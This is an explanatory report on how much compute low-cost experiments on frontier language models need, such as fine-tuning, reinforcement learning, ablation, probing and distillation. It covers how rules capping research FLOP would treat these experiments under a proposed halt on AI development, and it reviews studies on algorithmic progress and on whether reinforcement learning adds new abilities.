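# Low-compute experiments on frontier AI models under limits on research compute

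## Research ceilings and trained models: the background

A research ceiling is a rule that restricts or forbids AI experiments that use more than a set number of computing operations. The idea comes from proposals to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Most of those proposals would limit training runs, the long computations that produce new models. A few would also limit research, because it reduces the computation that later training runs need. Regulators already use operation counts to identify large training runs, which makes the counts a natural way to define the restricted research too, but they work less well once a trained model exists. An experiment that starts from such a model may need very little additional computation, even though training the model took thousands of chips.

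### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts how the text continues. It computes the prediction through a long series of multiplications and additions involving stored numbers called weights, or parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them without an engineer choosing their values.

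The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. The model predicts each token in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and programming languages but only continues text. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, a base model also reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation.

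Post-training, which is any training after pretraining, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small, selected set of examples, in this case instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training changes the weights to favour whatever scored well. In the best-known version, a second network scores the attempts, and developers train that network on thousands of human rankings to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can score the attempts instead.

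Post-training has used little compute compared with pretraining. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. The largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, excluding a small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that post-training methods could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the 1 per cent figure is probably out of date for the newest models.

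A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, from which further work can start. One example is OLMo 3 7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters that appears in *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model. Its developers pretrained it once and released three lines of post-training from it. One aims at explicit reasoning, another aims at conversation, and the third applies reinforcement learning directly, without fine-tuning on examples first. OLMo 3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, so an outsider can start a fourth line without repeating the pretraining.

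Reuse takes so little compute because a checkpoint is a file that can be copied without any training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett also notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a handful can run it afterwards. Because copies leave no reliable trace, a government that had deleted a model might be unable to prove to a rival that no copy survived.

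### Counting the operations

Compute is measured here in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A total in FLOP measures how much work a computation took, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second.

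For language models, two standard estimates are enough for most purposes:

- running a model costs about 2 × active parameters × tokens
- training a model costs about 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 2 arises because each weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token in the forward calculation. Training adds a backward calculation, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward one, adding 4 for a total of 6. The formulas count only active weights because many large models send each token through only some of their weights. Both formulas are estimates that leave out some work, notably the comparisons a model makes between distant tokens in a very long text, but they are accurate enough for questions whose possible answers differ by factors of a thousand.

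A single invented model, the reference checkpoint, can serve for every worked example. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token, and its pretraining covered 20 trillion tokens. The cost of that pretraining was therefore

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Running the model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. With the compute used to pretrain it, the model could process 60 trillion tokens.

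The reference checkpoint took two to three times as much training compute as the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), so the most heavily trained closed models of late 2026 probably took a good deal more than the reference checkpoint. If anything, then, the reference checkpoint understates the training compute behind an experiment on a frontier model.

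Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that advocates a halt and employs both Barnett and Scher. At the same rate, the 16 chips would need 24 years to produce the reference checkpoint, and 10,000 H100s working together with no loss of efficiency would need two weeks.

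### Why a halt on training might extend to research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes AI progress to three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. A limit on training runs restricts only compute. Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a model that once required far more than the limit allows will eventually be trainable within it.

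Scher and colleagues build their draft agreement around this worry. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think necessary. Their main reason is that the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. They assume it falls threefold each year, so inspectors would have to monitor chip clusters a third the size every year to keep the same assurance, until eventually consumer computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed about 7.2 times, which is close to two years of average progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. They add that an approach other than deep learning could succeed with far less computation, and an agreement based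 on counting FLOP would not prevent that.

The speed of this erosion is hard to pin down. The most recent estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), pools four earlier measurements and puts the efficiency gain at about 2.5 times a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 7.5. But half the weight in that pool goes to the falling cost of running models, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. For training compute, the latest best guess is Anson Ho's, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho puts the gain at around 10 times a year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and warns that this guess might change from day to day. The highest of these estimates is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might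 Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each of several scores on a capability index. The headline figure is an average weighted by the author's choice of weights, and the median across the scores is 16.

The spread matters for policy because it changes how long a limit on training would remain effective. Suppose a halt forbids training above 10^24 FLOP. At 2.5 times a year, someone could train a model as capable as the reference checkpoint within that limit after a little under three years. At 10 times a year it would take thirteen months, and at 60 times about seven months. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would likely need some restrictions on research. That follows if the higher rates are correct. At Tadepalli's central rate, a limit on training alone would lose less than half its effect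 in six months, and the case for restricting research would depend on the halt lasting years, as MIRI intends.

Researchers also dispute what the rates measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the move from an older type of network to the transformer and a later rebalancing of model size against quantity of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If that holds generally, much of the apparent progress from new ideas is an effect of ever larger runs, and a halt on large runs would slow that progress even without any rule about research. The finding calls for caution because, as Epoch AI points out in its article, it extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23.

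Ho thinks better data explains a large part of the gains. One way to improve the data is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from while using 3 per cent of the training computation. Such savings depend on somebody having already trained the larger model. Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

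### A number as the definition of restricted research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research by subject, covering work that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification of the agreement, and would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, from whistleblower rewards to automated code review, but deliberately leaves open where the boundary between restricted and permitted research should be. That boundary is hard to draw because the same method can be useful on both sides of it. For example, a method that makes training more stable helps both a model for reading medical scans and a general-purpose model, so an official classifying the project has to judge its purpose.

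A ceiling in FLOP removes that task. The researcher can calculate an experiment's FLOP from a few numbers before starting, and an official with the same numbers gets the same result, whether the experiment aims at a safer model or a stronger one. MIRI makes a similar case for thresholds on training: developers can estimate the computation before a run begins, outsiders can check it by monitoring chips, and it rises with the cost of the work, so small projects are not burdened. MIRI concedes that FLOP is only a rough measure of capability and that the accounting rules still need precise definition.

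Those arguments concern training runs, and so do most published proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents a draft treaty whose main provision bans developing AI systems above a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI development but does not halt it, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling on every experiment would extend these proposals, but hardly anyone has worked one out in detail. The closest ideas limit total compute across experiments. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on all the compute that a company puts into research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap and a limit on single training runs as a backstop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier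 AI Models*, considers a budget for each researcher or developer, for instance 10^21 FLOP a month.

Barnett then asked what such caps would have prevented. The study lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the operations used for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and those for nine of the innovations used almost no compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the 36. Published papers leave out failed attempts, so the true totals were higher, but researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

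Barnett acknowledges that the study leaves out the compute used in the earlier work on which each innovation builds. This omission may not matter much for research that trains small models from scratch, but it matters a great deal for research on existing models. A halt would leave plenty of those available. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, even ones trained above its limit.

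Training a model of 100 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Fine-tuning the reference checkpoint on 20 million tokens uses the same amount. A ceiling that counts only an experiment's own compute, the FLOP spent in the experiment itself, must therefore permit both or forbid both. But the fine-tuning experiment also has inherited compute, the FLOP used to produce the checkpoint. This comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a million times the experiment's own compute.

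## What experiments on a trained model cost

The compute used by an experiment on a trained model is the number of tokens it processes times the operations per token. Reading or writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active weight, training on it takes 6, and reinforcement learning, which does both, takes about 8. Nearly all of the difference in compute between pretraining and the experiments below comes from the number of tokens. Pretraining the reference checkpoint took 20 trillion, while the experiments on it use between 10 million and 1.6 billion.

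Six hypothetical experiments illustrate how much compute such research takes, and can be used to test any rule limiting research compute. Five use the reference checkpoint, and the sixth trains a small model from scratch.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning repeats the arithmetic of pretraining on far fewer examples. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, counts the operations for an N-by-N matrix of weights. The forward pass takes N² multiply-adds. The backward pass takes N² to pass the error back to the previous layer and another N² to calculate how much each weight should change, for a total of 3N².

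**Test experiment 1** fine-tunes the reference checkpoint on 1,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each and goes through the set five times, which makes 50 million tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

The checkpoint's pretraining took 400,000 times as much.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this experiment on a smaller model. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each. They chose 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and variety, which came to 4.7 million tokens. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on this set, again in five passes. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). By the formula, it used 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about 18 per cent of what the chips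 could have done in that time at their rated speed. The textbook-style review *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the cost as a few tens of dollars.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. It reached 17 when a program also stopped it from ending its reasoning too soon, by deleting the end marker and inserting the word "Wait". The test is small, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that scores can shift between identical runs. The gain from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent on a set of 500 competition problems is stronger evidence.

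A later paper, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), criticises another part of the study, the claim that the model's accuracy rises steadily the longer it thinks. It finds that most of the effect comes from cutting the model off early at the low end, and that adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results. The criticism does not apply to the increase from 8 to 15, which required neither early cutoffs nor adding "Wait".

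The 26 minutes also exclude preparing the training data. Gemini's reasoning averaged about 3,600 tokens per example across the full pool, or about 210 million tokens in total. Google has not published that model's size, but generating as much text with the reference checkpoint would take 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, nine times as much compute as the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning left most of that text unused, and training on the whole pool instead brought no substantial gain over the 1,000 examples.

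Researchers can also fine-tune without changing the original weights. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze each weight table and add to it the product of two thin tables, which are the only ones they train. One is N by R and the other R by N, where R (the rank) is much smaller than N. Training skips the step of working out changes to the original table, but the thin tables add a little work, so the count falls from 3N² to 2N² + 6NR. With N at 8,192 and R at 16, that is 67 per cent of the compute of full fine-tuning. Test experiment 1 would fall from 3 × 10^19 to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

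LoRA's saving in hardware matters more than its saving of a third in compute, which is small when experiments differ by factors of thousands. Full fine-tuning keeps several extra numbers in memory for every weight, often at higher precision, and according to Thinking Machines Lab it usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model. LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model whose weights fill a terabyte needs 13 of them just to load. Full fine-tuning might then require well over a hundred, even for a job that takes less than an hour.

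LoRA uses less compute than full fine-tuning and gives up little in quality. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On datasets of typical post-training size, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning, provided that the adapters covered all the layers. It fell behind when the data held more information than the adapters could store, and in some settings when each update used a large batch of examples. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the results with the company's standard tools.

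### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model first has to generate the text it trains on, which takes 2 FLOP per active weight. The training program then compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem and adjusts the weights. The adjustment takes the usual 6 FLOP, for a total of 8 FLOP per active weight.

**Test experiment 2** uses 10,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, all 10,000 tokens long. The model therefore writes and learns from 1.6 billion tokens:

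8 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^9 = 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

This is 43 times the cost of the fine-tuning experiment, mainly because there are 32 times as many tokens.

Scoring takes almost no compute here, since an ordinary program can compare a final answer with the right one. Tasks without a clear right answer need a second model as judge. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) therefore splits total compute into writing attempts, updating the model and scoring. If a judge as large as the reference checkpoint read every attempt, compute would rise from 8 to 10 FLOP per active weight, and the experiment would take 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Wilhelm wants papers to publish the split along with the total, because a larger model uses up the same budget with fewer attempts or updates.

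LoRA cuts the learning step from 6 to 4 FLOP per parameter per token, so test experiment 2 would take 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank 1, the smallest possible adapter, matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its proposed explanation is that a score provides very little information, roughly one bit per attempt. One of the experiments used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. This argument applies to the usual algorithms, which learn from a single score at the end of each attempt, but other algorithms might extract more information.

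A FLOP count understates how long reinforcement learning occupies the hardware, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their rated speed in pretraining and fine-tuning but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. On those assumptions, test experiment 1 takes between 24 and 56 H100-hours, and test experiment 2 takes between 1,800 and 7,200.

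The Chinese company DeepSeek published the cost of a full-scale example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, on 512 H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Preparing fine-tuning examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on the hardest level of a standard mathematics test rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

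The $294,000 that newspapers often quoted as the model's price covers neither the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model nor the base model, on which DeepSeek had spent about $6 million, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out.

At Epoch AI's rates, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took between 1.8 × 10^22 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or 5.3 million attempts. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so if the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the rule of 8 gives a rough check of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the range. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1-Zero therefore inherited about 45 to 180 times as much compute as its reinforcement learning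 used. For test experiment 2, the multiple is about 9,000.

Most academic work with reinforcement learning is far smaller. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (November 2026) trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to write summaries from which a second, fixed model could continue a long problem. Each 80-step run took 8 to 18 H100-hours, including time on the chip that ran the second model. The longest run used at most about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half the compute of test experiment 1. R1-Zero used at least a thousand times as much, so knowing that an experiment uses reinforcement learning is almost no help in estimating its compute.

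### Ablation, probing and distillation

An ablation switches off part of a model and measures how much worse the model becomes. The researcher might replace the output of one layer with zeros, or with its average value, and then run the model on a set of test texts. No weight changes, so there is no backward calculation and each token costs only 2 FLOP per active weight. But every part needs its own run. **Test experiment 3** makes 100 ablations and tests each on 5 million tokens:

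2 × 10^11 × 100 × 5 × 10^6 = 10^20 FLOP.

Probing needs only one run. The model reads a collection of texts while a program records its internal activity, and the researcher trains a small classifier to predict something from the recording, for instance whether a statement is true. **Test experiment 4** does this over 10 million tokens:

2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

Training the classifiers adds almost no compute. If each of 100 layers produces 10,000 numbers per token and the researcher trains one simple classifier per layer, a pass over all the recordings takes 6 × 10^13 FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of the compute needed to run the model on the texts. Storing the recordings is a bigger problem than computing with them.

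The cost of distillation falls on two models, the teacher that writes the training text and the student that learns from it. In **test experiment 5** the reference checkpoint writes 1 billion tokens and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them once:

2 × 10^11 × 10^9 + 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

The teacher accounts for four-fifths of this. A billion tokens are far too few to train a model of that size from scratch, so the student must be an existing model, and its pretraining also counts as inherited compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 the same way but with more data, fine-tuning six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 examples.

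The teacher can run on someone else's chips. Muennighoff and colleagues also used distillation to train s1, and they obtained Gemini's reasoning through Google's online service, so Google's computers did the part that needed more compute.

### A small model from scratch

**Test experiment 6** makes no use of a frontier model. It pretrains a model of 3 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens:

6 × 3 × 10^9 × 6 × 10^11 = 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

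| Test experiment | Tokens | Own compute (FLOP) | Inherited compute as a multiple of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning | 50 million | 3 × 10^19 | 400,000 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | 1.6 billion | 1.3 × 10^21 | about 9,000 |
| 3. Ablation | 500 million | 10^20 | 120,000 |
| 4. Probing | 10 million | 2 × 10^18 | 6 million |
| 5. Distillation | 1 billion | 2.5 × 10^20 | at least 48,000 |
| 6. Pretraining a small model | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | none |

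The sixth experiment costs more than six times as much as the other five combined, and it would produce a weak model by 2026 standards.

Real projects show the same reversal. *DeepLoop* (2026) studies transformers that send a text through the same layers several times, and trains them from scratch at the sizes of GPT-2's small and medium versions, which have a few hundred million parameters at most. Single runs took between 37 and 620 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200, whose rated speed equals the H100's. The 16 main runs took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and trial runs and variants left out of the paper took about 7,000 more. The whole project used roughly 10^22 FLOP, as much as test experiment 6. Its smallest run used five times the GPU-hours of s1's fine-tuning, for a model about 250 times smaller.

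DeepLoop is also unusual in publishing how much compute its unreported work used. If the ratio of unreported to reported compute is similar in other projects, a published experiment may have used two or three times the compute stated in its paper. That would not change the order of the table.

### Where post-training has become expensive

The estimate of around 1 per cent for fine-tuning comes from an earlier period. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for improving finished models. They estimated that fine-tuning a model to use a web browser took about 0.01 per cent of the original training compute, and fine-tuning it to follow instructions took about 0.3 per cent. Further training on cleaned-up scientific text was an outlier at about 10 per cent. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against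 Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) also found less than 10 per cent in all three model families they compared.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning changed this. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. That appears to be a ratio of GPU-hours; in FLOP it would be between 0.5 and 2 per cent, given the lower speed of the chips. The paper also notes that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold from its reasoning model o1 to its successor, o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training alone.

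The study by Khatri and colleagues shows how much such work now takes even on a small model. Its subject is how performance grows with the compute put into reinforcement learning, and the experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200, a chip about two and a half times as fast as the H100. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each run:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

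R is the share of problems solved after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Trials of single design choices on an 8-billion-parameter model stopped at about 4,000 GPU-hours each because some variants became unstable beyond that. The method ScaleRL combines the best choices. Further runs, each retraining with one component of ScaleRL removed, took 16,000 GPU-hours apiece. A final run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half predicted the second half closely.

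At Epoch AI's rates for reinforcement learning, the final run used between 4 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the whole study used several times that. Each of the 16,000-hour runs was an ablation that removed part of a training method rather than part of a model, and each used at least 7 × 10^21 FLOP. A single ablation in test experiment 3 uses 10^18 FLOP, even though its model has more than ten times as many active parameters.

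The researchers could have learned some of this from smaller runs. The fitted curves are meant to let others judge a method early and stop, which reduces the compute that later research needs. But Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better with little compute end up with a lower ceiling. One change, a more precise calculation in the model's last layer, raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent of problems solved. To get a stable fit, they had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, so a run of a few GPU-hours would fall entirely within the part they discarded.

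The most extensive work on trained models has come from companies that build on other developers' checkpoints. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model that Cursor, a code-editor company, built on Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued the pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The resulting model scored 73.7 per cent on a public test of software repairs in several programming languages, which Cursor calls comparable to the best systems of the time.

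Although Cursor had the resources for the large run, it used smaller experiments to plan it. To test whether the extra pretraining was worthwhile, Cursor tried three amounts of it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that predicted code better after the extra pretraining also scored higher after reinforcement learning.

*Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), reports that 85 per cent of the total compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, went into Cursor's own training on top of the Kimi checkpoint. If the other 15 per cent is Kimi's original training, Cursor used between five and six times as much compute as Moonshot had. At the same ratio, post-training the reference checkpoint would take 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50,000 times as much as test experiment 2.

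The 85 per cent figure can't be assumed to be typical of the frontier. Cursor got its base model free and wanted it for one kind of work, so it had good reason to spend mostly on the later stages. The large laboratories pay for both pretraining and the later stages, and they do not publish how they split their spending. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released curves showing how well their pretrained models predict text, but Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure is independent of the reinforcement learning that follows. The curves therefore can't be used to work out the split.

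Two papers reach different conclusions about how best to divide a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained many small models and concluded that reinforcement learning should get a growing share as the total budget rises. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining always keeps the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls. Neither result comes from anywhere near frontier scale, and no public evidence establishes the share for a leading model of 2026.

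In the lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026), who builds open models, says that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach for all but a few organisations, as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

Reproducing a laboratory's whole post-training is therefore no longer a low-compute experiment, and neither is comparing training methods to find out which will keep working in a long run. Repeating R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts on the reference checkpoint, at 10,000 tokens each, would take 4 × 10^22 FLOP, four times as much as test experiment 6. Agents that work for hours on one task produce much longer attempts, and the compute needed rises at least in proportion to their length. Probing, ablating parts of a finished model, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples and short runs of reinforcement learning still take as little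 compute as the table shows.

Low-compute experiments can also build on compute-intensive ones. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 write new reasoning for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the fine-tuning, changing only the teacher model. The share of problems solved on the 2025 edition of AIME, which was new at the time, rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent. DeepSeek had used 147,000 GPU-hours to post-train R1.

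## How far the results depend on frontier scale

Probing the reference checkpoint takes a six-millionth of the compute used to train it, but this ratio does not show whether the probe needed such a large model. A researcher may choose a frontier model only because it is easy to download, and could have learned the same thing from a much smaller one. A counterfactual test is to ask whether the same procedure would give the same result on a model trained with one-hundredth of the compute. For the reference checkpoint, that is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a model with 10 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so it increases 100-fold in about three years.

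A result can fail the test for three reasons. The experiment may produce a model that is capable only because its base model was. The phenomenon under study may appear only in large models. Or the experiment may test a method that people want to use on large models, in which case success on a small model would not be enough to show that the method works on large ones.

Hardly any studies have compared two models that differ only in training compute, because developers seldom release such pairs. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models with different numbers of parameters. Parameter count is a rough substitute for training compute, since a small model trained on a lot of text can take more compute than a larger one trained on little.

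### Products that owe their ability to the base

DeepSeek came close to testing how much scale matters when it distilled R1 into six open models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the four Qwen models solved 28.9 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 per cent at 7 billion, 69.7 per cent at 14 billion and 72.6 per cent at 32 billion. The teacher and the examples were the same, so most of that spread must come from the base models. But nearly all of the improvement came by 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 70.0 per cent, so with a strong teacher, a medium-sized base did about as well as larger ones.

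In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts rather than from a teacher. Researchers disagree about whether this adds ability or only draws out what the model gained in pretraining. If it only draws out existing ability, the base model limits how capable the trained model can become.

The usual algorithm, which scores a group of attempts against their average, gives some reason to expect a limit. It calculates for each attempt

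A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every attempt fails, every r equals the average and A is zero throughout (programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The model then learns nothing from that problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out. Test experiment 2 makes 16 attempts per problem. A base that solves a problem one time in ten will succeed at least once in 81 per cent of such groups. One that solves it one time in a thousand will do so in 1.6 per cent.

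Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for the limit by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will usually fail at k = 1, but at k = 256 it has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. They compared base models and other starting models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. During one training run, the share of training problems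 solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. However, a model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k.

In hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics and to five of six in AIME 2024. These samples are small, but the programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

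In the best-known reply, ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that longer training does expand what a model can solve, especially in areas where the base model had learned little. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Long runs tend to make a model's answers increasingly similar, which leaves it with nothing new to learn from. To prevent this, they penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with the current version.

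In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two ProRL models against their base on 3,404 questions, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. ProRL's lead author, Liu, is a co-author. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base never solved, and failed on 175 that the base had solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, which gives some support to the claim about less familiar areas. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the base up to the largest number of attempts.

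The same study shows why "no new ability" can be a misleading summary. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model was right on the first attempt 96 per cent of the time and the base model 12 per cent, although both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. Training added nothing by the pass@k standard, but someone using the base model would have to pick the right answer out of 2,048, which is easy only with an automatic check.

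*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined what such gains consist of by comparing 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Yang split each gain in first-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing within the allowed number of tokens, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight tries. The last part, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Eight failed tries is a lenient test of whether a problem was beyond the starting model, so the small figure is strong evidence that training made few new problems solvable. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5 per cent of these successes held up. However, all 20 models had started from reasoning models,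 which may have left less for training to add.

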